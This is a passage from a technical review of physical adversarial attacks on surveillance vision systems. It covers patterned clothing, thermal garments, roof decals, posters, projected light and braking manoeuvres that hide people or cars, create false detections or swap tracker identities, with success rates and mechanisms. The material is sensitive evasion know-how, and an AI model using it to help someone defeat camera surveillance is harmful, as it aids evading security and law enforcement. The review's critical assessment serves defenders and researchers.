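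Simulations of the same design give less consistent results. In one, the success rate was near 100% for cameras looking down at up to 60 degrees and fell to about 57% when the camera was almost overhead. In another, with the camera fixed at 60 degrees, the success rate on a sunny day was between 29% and 46%, depending on the detector used to compute the pattern. On a clear night it was 54% to 79%, but the detector also missed 31% of people in ordinary clothing under those conditions. *AdvSerial* recommends mounting cameras at more than 45 degrees to resist such patterns, but its first simulation supports that advice only for much steeper angles.

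The clothing was also far less effective against a recent detector it had not been designed for. YOLOv8 detected 63.81% of people wearing a version computed on YOLOv2, while YOLOv12 detected 92.38%. Patterns computed for newer models can still be effective against recent detectors, as *AdvReal* reports more than 90% success with such patterns at 4 metres, both from the front and at an oblique angle.

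### Thirty misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a person in 75% of frames, roughly the rate in *AdvSerial*. To stay hidden for 1.2 seconds from a camera that records 25 frames a second, the person needs 30 misses in a row. If each miss were independent, like separate throws of a die, the chance would be

0.75³⁰ ≈ 0.00018

or about once in 5,600 tries. A ten-second pass offers many places for such a run to begin, but the chance of finding one anywhere in it would still be only about 1%. By this calculation, the pattern would be almost useless against an alarm that needs just one detection.

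Real frames are not independent, because someone walking at a normal pace moves only about 6 centimetres between frames, and the light and viewing angle hardly change. The detector therefore tends to produce the same result from one frame to the next. Misses and detections both come in stretches, with the misses perhaps occurring while the wearer faces the camera. In an extreme case, a pattern might hide its wearer completely in three passes out of four and not at all in the fourth. Its success rate per frame would also be 75%, but 30 misses in a row would occur in three-quarters of passes, compared with one in a hundred if frames were independent.

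Many studies still report only a success rate per frame. *VFACamou* (2026), for example, filmed printed clothing outdoors with changing postures, views and distances, and measured success as the share of frames in which the detector missed the person.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often a detector missed a person in patterned clothing, both in individual frames and throughout whole clips. They made patterned shirts, trousers and hats, filmed 200 clips indoors and outdoors, and ran YOLOv3 with a low confidence threshold of 0.3. Their "sequence-level attack success rate" was 86.2%, but despite its name, this is the share of missed frames averaged over the clips. The detector missed the person from beginning to end in only 39.6% of clips. That is still far more than would be expected if each frame had an independent 86.2% chance of a miss, in which case the detector would miss the person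 throughout a 50-frame clip only about once in 1,700 times.

They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Frames missed | Clips with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without training on whole sequences | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the patterned hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Without simulated cloth movement | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Training on whole sequences, which puts extra weight on the frames where the detector is most confident, raised the share of fully hidden clips more than ninefold. More surprisingly, the second and third rows show that the version without the hat did worse per frame but hid three times as many people for an entire clip. Per-frame results alone would therefore rank these two versions in the wrong order for someone trying to get past a camera unseen.

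*AdvSerial* also trained its pattern on consecutive frames, with a penalty that grows when a detection interrupts a long run of misses. In a simulated street crossing with the camera 4.5 metres up, YOLOv2's longest run of misses was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29. At 25 frames a second, 11 frames last less than half a second, a gap many trackers can bridge.

For this reason *AdvSerial* tested four trackers as well. The table gives the rate of tracking failures and the longest loss of the target, first with ordinary clothing and then with the pattern:

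| Tracker | Failures | Longest loss, in frames |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.69% → 56.72% | 10 → 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8.46% → 89.46% | 8 → 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.62% → 29.23% | 13 → 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% → 6.15% | 6 → 8 |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack rely on a detector's boxes and have little other information to use when the detector stops producing them. ByteTrack also uses low-scoring boxes that other trackers discard, but the pattern pushed many scores below its lower threshold too. QDTrack relies more on the target's appearance in earlier frames and recovered more often. SiamRPN++ was barely affected because it doesn't use the detector and instead searches each frame for something resembling a stored picture of the target. Because it needs that picture to start, it can follow a known person but cannot detect a new one. *AdvSerial* acknowledges that systems which combine evidence over many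 frames more aggressively might resist its clothing.

### Night cameras and heat cameras

Many surveillance cameras use a filter to keep infrared light off the sensor by day. At night they remove the filter and light the scene with near-infrared lamps around the lens, whose light people cannot see. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* that the sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond almost equally to this light, so the picture is grey. Dyed fabrics also reflect it in much the same way whatever their colour, so prints fade and most clothes look plain and pale. A printed pattern that works in daylight may therefore disappear at night.

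Niu and colleagues argue that person detectors for night cameras are fragile because they are trained almost entirely on images of pale, plain clothing. They made clothing with materials that appear very bright or very dark under the camera's own lamps, whatever their visible colour. In a black-box attack, a program searched by trial and error for an effective arrangement of these materials. The clothing deceived a YOLO-based person detector, and it could be designed to look fairly normal to people nearby.

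Thermal cameras need no lamp because they record the heat that surfaces give off. A person normally stands out against a cooler background, and the colour of their shirt hardly matters. To create a pattern, clothing has to change how warm different parts of the body appear. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put insulating pieces inside a garment that looks ordinary to the eye. They computed where to place the pieces using thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors.

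The clothing made by Zhu and colleagues hid people from YOLOv9 in 80.11% of indoor trials and 76.85% of outdoor trials. Placing the insulating pieces at random reduced these rates to 26.53% and 23.03%. Insulation alone therefore has some effect, but choosing where to place it adds more than 50 percentage points. An earlier design by the same group took seven people 15 days to make, and the group says the new one needs much less material and work.

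### Whether a second sensor protects

A thermal camera mounted beside an ordinary one adds a second sensor and separate evidence, whereas a near-infrared night mode only changes the light used by the same camera. Ordinary printing has little effect on a thermal picture, so a thermal detector should still find someone whose shirt hides them in visible light. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that, for systems with both kinds of camera, results from visible light alone can overstate or understate the risk. They also suggest treating disagreement between the two cameras as a warning sign.

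Combining visible-light and infrared cameras gives less protection against clothing designed to fool both. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heating element, which changes its appearance in both visible and infrared images within 50 seconds. The team filmed it in a lift, a street, a room and a shopping mall, and reports that more than 80% of detections disappeared.

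Long and colleagues scored visible and infrared detectors separately, so their rates don't directly show how often both would miss the wearer at once. If each misses 80% of frames, both miss the same frame between 60% and 80% of the time. A system that reports a person when either detector does can't be fooled more often than the detector that is harder to fool, but it also raises the false alarms of both. In digital tests, the visible-light detectors were harder to fool. The pattern hid people from four visible-light detectors at rates of 38.4% to 54.4% on one collection of photographs, and from four infrared detectors at 80.2% to 88.6% on another.

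Other systems fuse the visible and thermal images and produce a single score. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested specially designed clothing against several detectors that combine the images in different ways. Five volunteers appeared in groups of two to four. Some wore the designed clothing, while others wore ordinary clothes or random patterns, or held an earlier type of patch. The designed clothing evaded several of the detectors across different scenes, angles and distances. Adding a second sensor makes an attack harder and defeats a simple printed shirt, but clothing designed for both sensors can still evade detection.

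### Few wearers, known detectors, helpful volunteers

These experiments show that clothing can hide people from real detectors through real cameras, including at night. Comparisons between a designed pattern and a random one are fairly trustworthy where researchers filmed both under the same conditions, but the success rates are less reliable.

The samples in these experiments are small. Wei and colleagues photographed one person carrying the patch and succeeded in 19 of 20 pictures, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 75% to 99.9%. Even that range assumes the pictures were independent, but they came from only four sessions. Five volunteers are better than one, but a garment that worked for only 55% of people would still hide all five in about one experiment in 20.

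The designers usually knew which detector they had to fool, and most of them tested their own patterns. Patterns often do worse when others test them, as AdvCaT did in two later studies. However, the later researchers had a reason to want the older design to look weak, and they used different detectors and camera angles, so AdvCaT's actual effectiveness may lie between the original and later results.

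The participants also cooperated, walking agreed routes at agreed distances with no coat or bag over the pattern. Long and colleagues made shirts from the ten patterns that had done best in digital tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes existing attacks as effective in controlled settings but not very robust to physical variation. An attacker could gain some of these advantages by rehearsing at home with a similar camera and waiting for a quiet moment, but could not rehearse against the detector if the operator kept its identity secret.

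These studies all counted bounding boxes or tracks, and none measured how often a complete system, including its alarm rule and staff, failed to respond to a person wearing the clothing.

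## Experiments with cameras looking down from the air

A camera on a drone or a tall building mostly sees roofs, bonnets, heads and shoulders, so a pattern printed on somebody's chest has little effect. A car roof suits an attacker better because it is large, flat and rigid, but a drone can change its height and angle within seconds, which changes how the pattern looks. A flat roof seen from 70 degrees off the vertical appears about a third as long as it does from directly above.

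Printed colour also changes on its way to the detector in several ways, most of which digital tests leave out. The printer replaces colours it cannot reproduce, haze lowers contrast over long distances, the lens blurs fine edges, and video compression discards faint detail. Most video formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so small areas that differ only in colour blur together sooner than areas that differ in brightness.

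### How many pixels a car or a person fills

If a camera points straight down, each pixel covers a piece of ground with the width

g = 2 × h × tan(θ/2) / W

where *h* is the height, θ the horizontal field of view and *W* the width of the image in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a drone camera with a field of view of 84 degrees and images 1,280 pixels wide. At 40 metres, this gives

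g = 2 × 40 × tan 42° / 1,280 ≈ 0.056 metres

or 5.6 centimetres per pixel. The table applies the formula to a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and to a standing person who measures about 50 by 30 centimetres from above. The last column gives the width of the narrowest pair of light and dark stripes that the camera can record, which is two pixels.

| Height | Car, in pixels | Person, in pixels | Narrowest pair of stripes |
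|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 160 × 64 | 18 × 11 | 6 cm |
| 40 m | 80 × 32 | 9 × 5 | 11 cm |
| 60 m | 53 × 21 | 6 × 4 | 17 cm |
| 120 m | 27 × 11 | 3 × 2 | 34 cm |

Detail smaller than the area covered by one pixel blends into an average colour. A 4K camera with the same lens would record three times as many pixels in each direction, but the extra detail is lost if the detector shrinks the frame before processing it.

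Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal for vehicle roofs that was 2 metres wide and 256 coloured cells across. From 40 metres it would be 36 pixels wide, with each pixel blending about seven cells, so they blurred the decal to match the camera's resolution while computing it. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, it defeated a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, in 69.1% of cases at 19 to 30 metres. The rate fell to 18.2% at 30 to 40 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the decline came from the pattern losing its effect. Success also fell as the view moved away from vertical, from 28.9% within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees.

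### Patches that failed in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study, reports the most complete failure of printed patches viewed from the air. The researchers attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of them retrained on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. They designed the patches to attract false detections and suppress the detection of nearby vehicles.

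In the digital test on drone images, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a patch of random colours had no effect. Recall, the share of real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch therefore made the detector produce many false boxes but hid very few vehicles.

The researchers then printed patches up to 1.2 metres square, put them on a Jeep's roof and on the ground along its route, and filmed the Jeep with a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. They found no frame in 22 videos in which a patch worked as intended.

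Printing alone does not explain this, because close-up phone pictures of the printed sheets still produced many false detections. The patches also worked when the researchers pasted them digitally into the desert footage. Hartnett and colleagues mainly suspect the change in size. Each pixel in the satellite images covered 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect. With the 84-degree lens from the calculation above, the printed sheet would have been about 11 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel frame.

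The researchers computed most of these patches without expectation over transformation. They added random changes of size for one patch, but this did not work. The experiment shows that a patch designed at the wrong scale fails, but it is weaker evidence that a patch designed for the right height would also fail.

### On the roof or on the ground

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed patterns for the heights from which the camera would view them. They photographed a side street from 40 metres up in a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They used hundreds of these photographs to compute the patterns in a white-box attack on a detector they had trained themselves. One design was a sheet for the car's roof, and the other was three long strips laid on the ground around the car. They then filmed printed copies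 at the same two places.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests of both designs on the side street. For the printed patterns, they reproduce the measurements of Du and colleagues. The two studies agree closely on the digital results, with average falls in the detector's objectness score of 71% and 73% for the roof sheet and 81% and 86% for the strips. The table compares the digital and physical results of Du and colleagues, whose two measures average the scores slightly differently:

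| Place and design | Digital fall in score | Digital fall with a random pattern | Physical fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Side street, strips | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
| Car park, roof | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

On the side street, the printed roof sheet worked as well as its digital version. The strips worked better than the roof sheet in digital tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of view disturb, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car.

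In the car park, the score fell by 79% for a blue car in the shade and by 25% for a white car in the sun. With only one car in each condition, the effects of paint and light can't be separated. For a car that normally scores 0.9, a 79% fall would leave a score of 0.19, which most systems would discard, while a 25% fall would leave 0.68, and the car would still be detected.

Du and colleagues did not film a random pattern for comparison. In the car park, two of the three cars had smaller falls than a random pattern had caused in digital tests, so those falls may have had little to do with the design. Woo and Lee's new tests raise the same doubt, because a random roof pattern cut average precision from 56.2 to 20.0 on a 100-point scale, and the designed one cut it to 6.0. Nearly three-quarters of the designed pattern's effect therefore came from covering part of the car, regardless of the design.

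### Limiting the pattern to real ink

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it to measure what their own printer had produced, instead of using the usual generic list of printable colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than those requested. They then computed two decals with the same settings, except that one could use only the measured colours.

Over three runs of each version, limiting the attack to the measured palette strengthened it against three of six standard segmentation models and weakened it against two of four object detectors. Three other palettes, matched to the measured one in number of colours and vividness, had success rates between 3.5% and 13.6%, so neither property explained the differences. Defenders therefore cannot rely on poor colour reproduction to weaken the attack.

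For surveillance, the more important comparison is between the designed decals and an ordinary one. In simulated views of three vehicles, the designed decals made the four object detectors lose the vehicle in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases, while an ordinary decal did so in 1.1% to 4.9%. Compared with the ordinary decal, the design added at most 2.6 percentage points for any detector, and at most 1.9 for the detector the researchers had used to compute it. It added 59.6 points against one segmentation model, but that model properly located the vehicle in only 27% of views to begin with.

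Digital demonstrations can make an attack look much stronger than it would be in practice if the pattern is fitted to one picture, because a printed decal on a real vehicle's roof can't be replaced for each frame. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 images, every one defeated the segmentation model. A single decal that had to work for every vehicle and view succeeded in 41.7% of the same images.

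Shrestha and colleagues tested the decal on toy-sized metal cars, photographed so that each filled about as much of the picture as a real car seen from a drone. In 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the car every time, with and without the decal. The simulation had predicted that the decal would hide the car from the detector 12.1% of the time. If that rate were correct and the photographs independent, the decal would still fail 21 times in a row about once in 15 attempts (0.879²¹ ≈ 0.067). The photographs came from only seven camera positions, which weakens the evidence further. Shrestha and colleagues therefore claim only that the true rate in these conditions is probably below 13.3%.

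### From a simulated car to a real one

A pattern over the whole body avoids the limits of a small patch. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a Peugeot saloon in printed film, leaving the windows, wheels and lights clear. They took 394 pictures of the car with and without the film, from the ground and from a roof about two storeys up. The table shows how often three detectors missed the car, first without the camouflage and then with it:

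| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

For YOLOv5, the camouflage added 31 percentage points to the miss rate in simulation and 13 on the real car. For RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it added 50 points in simulation but only 2.5 on the real car. YOLOv5, however, missed the scale model less often with the camouflage than without it.

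Printing and daylight caused only part of this gap. The researchers had computed the pattern for a different car and an older detector, then stretched it to fit the Peugeot and enlarged it from the size of a 1:24 model. An attacker who computed the pattern for the right car would avoid some of that loss. The researchers also took the pictures with and without camouflage about a week apart. Two other detectors missed the camouflaged car less often than the plain one, by 1.4 and 3.2 points, so a 2.5-point difference for RT-DETR could easily come from the weather or the camera positions.

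Di and colleagues also took 26 pictures from a drone, in which various detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. They argue that overhead views are especially vulnerable because the patterned roof dominates and the wheels are hidden. This is plausible, but they report no success rate and no matching results for the plain car. Their detectors had learned from everyday photographs. Hartnett and colleagues tested a version of Faster R-CNN that had only that kind of training, and its average precision on aerial photographs was 0.00 before they added any patch. Some of the strange labels may therefore come from the unfamiliar view.

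### Clothing filmed by a drone

People are harder than cars to camouflage from the air because they are smaller and change shape as they move. *VFACamou* describes a patterned shirt and trousers meant to hide people from drones, with colours chosen to suit the surroundings. In digital tests, the clothing hid its wearer in 93.0% of images from Faster R-CNN, the detector used to compute the pattern. Four earlier designs had success rates between 2.7% and 43.3%. The new clothing's rate fell to 59.0% when the person's size was not varied during the computation. Against detectors not used in the computation, the clothing's success rate ranged from 40.3% for YOLOv3 to 95.6% for FCOS and Mask R-CNN.

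In the physical test, a drone filmed one person wearing the printed clothing. *VFACamou* concludes that the pattern remained effective, but it presents the success rates only in a chart, so readers can't calculate the exact gap from the digital result. It also doesn't describe any footage of the same person in ordinary clothes. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the detector missed the person because of the pattern or because of distance.

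The pattern was computed using camera angles only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. A drone 50 metres away stays within that range only if it flies no more than about 16 metres above its target. At a distance of 40 metres, the camera from the earlier calculation shows a person 1.7 metres tall as about 30 pixels high from the side, but only 9 by 5 pixels from directly above. *AdvTiles* had high success from most sides of the wearer, but those tests also used cameras on the ground, so neither study shows that clothing works from directly overhead.

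### How far digital results overstate the risk

Du and colleagues call physical attacks on aerial detectors a realistic threat, while Hartnett and colleagues conclude that current methods pose no serious threat. Much of the disagreement comes from the pictures each team used to design its attack. Both teams had access to the detectors, but Du and colleagues also had hundreds of pictures of the attack location taken from the height of the target camera. Hartnett and colleagues designed their patches on pictures taken elsewhere and at other scales.

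An attacker might be able to learn the height and angle of a fixed camera on a tall building, though probably not which detector it uses. A police drone's height and angle are harder to predict. Flying lower would not necessarily help the drone's operator, because the camera would then capture more detail of both the pattern and the car, and the decal worked best at low height in simulation. Viewing the car at a more slanted angle looks more promising.

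On balance, the evidence suggests that digital tests overstate the physical risk. The ground strips and the full-car camouflage lost much of their effect outdoors, and the desert patches lost all of it. But the roof sheets on the side street kept theirs, so no single correction can turn a digital result into an estimate of physical risk. The tests also don't show that aerial detectors are safe, because they involved few vehicles and mostly older detectors.

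Hartnett and colleagues write that an adversarial pattern matters only if it works better than simpler methods, such as a printed picture of some other object. Against object detectors, Shrestha and colleagues' adversarial decals were barely more effective than an ordinary decal. Covering a parked car with a tarpaulin or parking it under a tree may hide it from a drone better than an adversarial pattern, and would also hide it from the person watching the video.

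## Experiments that create false detections and false tracks

Researchers have caused false detections and mislabelled tracks using printed boards, projected light and particular ways of walking. However, many of the largest effects came from experiments that used software to alter pixels all over the picture in stored video, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do.

### A board that detectors report as a person

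In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a pattern that both creates a false person and confuses the tracker. They optimised the pattern to produce a false box close in size and position to the carrier's real box, and to lower the real box's score. If the false box fits the tracker's prediction for person 1 better than the real box does, the tracker assigns it the number 1 and gives the real person a new number.

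Long and colleagues measured success rates only on stored video, with their pattern pasted onto half of the people. Each rate is the number of identity switches as a share of the maximum they considered possible. With the tracker ByteTrack, their pattern reached 79.5% on one collection of street scenes, compared with 7.4% for the hiding patch of Thys and colleagues. When they removed the part of the objective that matched the false box to the real one, the rate fell to 7.2%, so a false box has little effect on the tracker unless it lies in the right place. They computed the pattern partly on pictures from the same collection, which probably inflated the result. On three other collections, the rate was between 38.8% and 65.9%.

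Researchers printed patterns on foam boards 50 centimetres wide and filmed a few scenes. The tracker gave a man carrying a board a new identity number within 30 frames. In another scene, the detector reported a free-standing board as a pedestrian, and the tracker changed the number of someone who walked behind it from 2 to 1. Plain white boards, plain black boards and an ordinary photograph did not disrupt the tracker. The boards with the designed patterns worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera and mostly within 15 degrees of facing it.

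A false detection of a person could set off an alarm for entry into a closed zone. The evidence for false gun detections is more indirect, because the model that labelled a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" was a classifier, not an object detector.

### Boxes too small to overlap

Non-maximum suppression deletes a box only if it overlaps a higher-scoring one. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) exploits this rule with an attack that raises the scores of as many candidate boxes as possible and shrinks them. Two boxes 100 pixels wide with centres 20 pixels apart overlap heavily, so the system keeps one. If both shrink to 15 pixels wide, they no longer touch, and the system keeps both.

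YOLOv3 normally produced 812 detection boxes on 100 stored photographs. After the attack it produced 286,469, or about 2,900 per photograph. In the strongest versions of the attack, 99.9% of the boxes were false.

Wang and colleagues then printed posters and tested them indoors. The largest poster worked up to 1.8 metres from the camera and up to 12 degrees above or below its line of sight. At that distance, a poster flat on a wall would have to hang within about 40 centimetres of the camera's height, which rules out most cameras on poles and ceilings.

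The number of false detections in digital tests depends on the software's limit on detections per picture. *Daedalus* and three later attacks were first tested with a limit of 30,000, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow systems down. The usual limit is 300. The survey describes an independent re-test by Monteuuis and colleagues under that limit, in which the four attacks still produced 152 to 300 detections, compared with six for an unaltered picture. But none of the attacks transferred between versions of YOLO, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the camera runs.

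Some of these attacks try to slow the system down. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) added false objects while preserving the real detections, so that the delay would occur without an obvious fault. The re-test suggests that this hardly works when a graphics processor removes duplicate detections, because the detector cannot pass on enough boxes to cause a serious delay.

Newer detectors that skip non-maximum suppression avoid this delay, but many false detections can still slow the tracker, which has to compare every box with every track. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown in a white-box attack on stored driving video. When they changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, detection and tracking with ByteTrack took 9% to 47% longer, but every frame was still ready within 33 milliseconds. With changes of up to 32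 levels, one combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed that deadline on every frame. A delay of a fraction of a second could matter in a car, but it matters much less for an alarm that a person then spends several seconds checking.

### Light from a projector

A projector can put a pattern on a wall or road without leaving anything behind. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes two projector attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars. DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average, so a scene with ten objects would appear to contain about 60, and the processing delay reached 8.1 seconds. SlowPerception caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and 97% of simulated drives ended in a collision.

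AttrackZone, which used a projector to take control of a tracker's bounding box, is closer to a surveillance setting. In *AdvSerial*, patterned clothing barely affected SiamRPN++, but AttrackZone works on trackers of the same type, so a tracker that resists patterned clothing may still be vulnerable to projected light. However, AttrackZone needs a dark scene, and anyone nearby can see the projected pattern.

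### Swapping numbers by walking

An attacker can also confuse a tracker even when the detector draws every box correctly. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who walks close to another person and changes speed abruptly, without using any pattern.

This works because many trackers predict each person's next position by assuming steady movement, then choose the pairing of boxes and predictions with the smallest total distance. Two people, A and B, swap numbers when

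d(A, prediction for B) + d(B, prediction for A) < d(A, prediction for A) + d(B, prediction for B)

where *d* is the distance between a detected box and a predicted one. Suppose A brakes suddenly at position 0, measured in pixels along a path, although the tracker predicted 100. B is at 80, and the prediction for B was 70. The correct pairing has a total distance of 100 + 10 = 110, but the swapped one has only 70 + 20 = 90, so the tracker swaps the two numbers. Real trackers usually measure how much the boxes overlap, but the principle is the same.

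In simulation, where a program computed every step, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs against SORT, the tracker it was designed for. Without any change, it succeeded in 74% to 93% of runs against five others. The researchers then filmed real walkers from a rooftop. The attacker knew where the camera was but not which tracker would process the video, and the target walked straight ahead at about 1.1 metres a second. The table gives the share of attempts in which one person's number passed to the other, with the rate for ordinary crossing paths in brackets:

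| Tracker | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The last three trackers also compare people's appearance, which helped Deep OC-SORT when the two walkers dressed differently. The attack failed every time against StrongSORT on the rooftop, although the computed paths had worked against it in 84% of simulated runs. A person can't follow a computed path exactly, and the simulated boxes were more accurate than a real detector's. StrongSORT was also the slowest of the six, which may deter operators with many cameras from using it.

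This is the most physically realistic experiment on swapped identities here, because the camera recorded real movement and nobody altered the video. But all the walkers belonged to the research team, and the target did not react to a stranger braking at close range. The error is also common without an attacker. In the team's real-world tests, which also included views from a car, the older tracker DeepSORT wrongly transferred an identity number in 22.5% to 40% of ordinary encounters.

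The harm from wrong track numbers depends on what the operator uses the tracks for. A crowd-density alarm only counts boxes, so it would work even if every track number were wrong. But an operator following a suspect marked as track 7 would end up watching a bystander if that number moved to the bystander's box, and no box would be missing to reveal the mistake.

Earlier research suggested that trackers keep working despite most detection errors. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a hiding attack must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect a tracker. That figure can't hold for every system, since the clothing in *AdvSerial* disrupted two trackers despite a lower per-frame success rate.

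### Trackers with a memory

Some newer trackers carry a learned record of each person from frame to frame, in a limited number of slots, instead of matching boxes to predicted positions. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five of these trackers in two ways. One attack fills the slots with false tracks until none are left for real people. The other alters the picture so that a person's new record no longer resembles the old one.

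All of these results come from stored video. The worst case was MeMOTR, a tracker with a long-term memory, in scenes with about 150 people per frame. Its rate of identity switches rose more than tenfold, from 0.46 to 4.90, and a combined score for detection and tracking fell from 69.6 to 37.7 out of 100. A memory that helps a tracker follow people through a crowd can also prolong an error. In one example, altering a single frame made MeMOTR lose everyone, and it did not start new tracks until 15 frames later.

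Whether the attacks by Bouzidi and colleagues outperform *Daedalus* depends on the tracker, although the researchers describe them as clearly better. Against MeMOTR in the crowded scenes, *Daedalus* lowered the combined score only to 62.5. Against MOTRv2, it did slightly more damage than the best new attack, with a final score of 29.3 compared with 29.6.

Computing each altered frame took about three seconds, while a camera recording 25 frames a second delivers a new one every 0.04 seconds. The attacker would also need access to the video feed. When Bouzidi and colleagues simulated blur or coloured stripes caused by interference with the camera itself, MeMOTR's rate of identity switches in the crowded scenes rose only from 0.46 to 0.58.

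### From false alarms to missed events

Dela Cruz and colleagues write that ghost detections can flood a surveillance system or distract its operators, but they do not measure either effect. The full argument for why flooding is dangerous has five steps:

1. An attacker causes many false alarms.
2. The alarms use up the reviewers' time.
3. Reviewers lose trust in the system and check its alarms less carefully.
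4. The operator raises the confidence threshold to reduce the load.
5. The system misses a real event.

The experiments above measured false boxes and tracks, not alarms. Thousands of false "person" boxes would probably trigger a single crowd-density alarm. A system that raises one alert per track would also raise only one for a poster it detects continuously. A false object that keeps getting a new track number could cause far more alerts.

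The false alarms build up if they arrive faster than someone can check them. Suppose one arrives every ten seconds and a single reviewer needs 15 seconds to check each. After ten minutes, 60 have arrived, the reviewer has checked 40, and a real alarm would wait five minutes behind the other 20. If each check takes five seconds, no queue forms. A five-minute delay may be all an attacker needs if the goal is only to distract the reviewer.

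Studies of other kinds of alarm, in hospitals and in laboratory tasks, have found that people tend to lose trust when most alarms are false, and they answer fewer of them or answer more slowly. It is uncertain how far this applies to camera alarms, because the reviewer receives a picture with each alert and can often see at once that it shows a poster.

The idea that the operator would raise the threshold is conjecture. Sending a guard to take down the poster would be simpler. The operator might also set the software to ignore that part of the picture. This could help the attacker more than a higher threshold would, because it would create a blind spot in a place the attacker chose.

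If the operator raises the threshold, the detector can miss more real events, as in the invented school example. How many more a given system would miss depends on how its scores are distributed.

### A computed pattern or a toy gun

Hartnett and colleagues' standard is that an adversarial pattern matters only if it works better than something simpler. That is hard to achieve here, because someone who wants a false gun alarm can use a toy gun. A toy gun requires no knowledge of the model and looks like a gun from many angles. A person reviewing the alarm may also mistake it for a real gun, but would still see a pattern that the detector labels "gun" as a pattern.

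Computing a pattern can also take little time or money. In *Daedalus*, one altered picture took about 22 minutes to compute on a single graphics card. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* mentions a digital attack that creates ghost objects for less than a dollar each, without knowledge of the target model. Plain props can cost more, such as a realistic printed mask of another person's face, which Nguyen and colleagues price at $200.

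Skilled work and failed attempts probably account for most of the cost of a physical pattern. Suppose a pattern takes 40 hours to develop at $50 an hour, and each use requires a new $20 print. Over 100 uses, the average cost is $40 per use. If 40% of them succeed, each false alarm costs $100, probably several times the price of a reusable toy gun.

A pattern has one practical advantage over a toy gun, since its owner can put it on a wall and leave. Someone has to hold the toy gun or leave it where people will find it, and police who arrive expecting an armed person may shoot whoever is holding it.

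## Flight tests on drones that follow a target

A drone that follows a target steers by the box its tracker draws around that target, so someone who can change the box can change where the drone flies. Two research teams have recently tested such attacks on commercial drones. One used a printed umbrella that makes the box shrink, and the other used sound that makes the camera turn.

### Holding the box at a constant size

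In the most common design, according to *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), the operator draws a box around a person on the controller's screen. The tracker stores that part of the picture and, like SiamRPN++, looks for it in each new frame. The drone then flies forward or back to keep the box at its original size. Xie and colleagues explain in the slides for their conference talk that the distance should stay constant because a drone that comes too close could hit the person, and one that falls too far behind records too little detail and may lose them.

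An object of height *s* at distance *d* from the camera has a height in the image, in pixels, of

p = f × s / d

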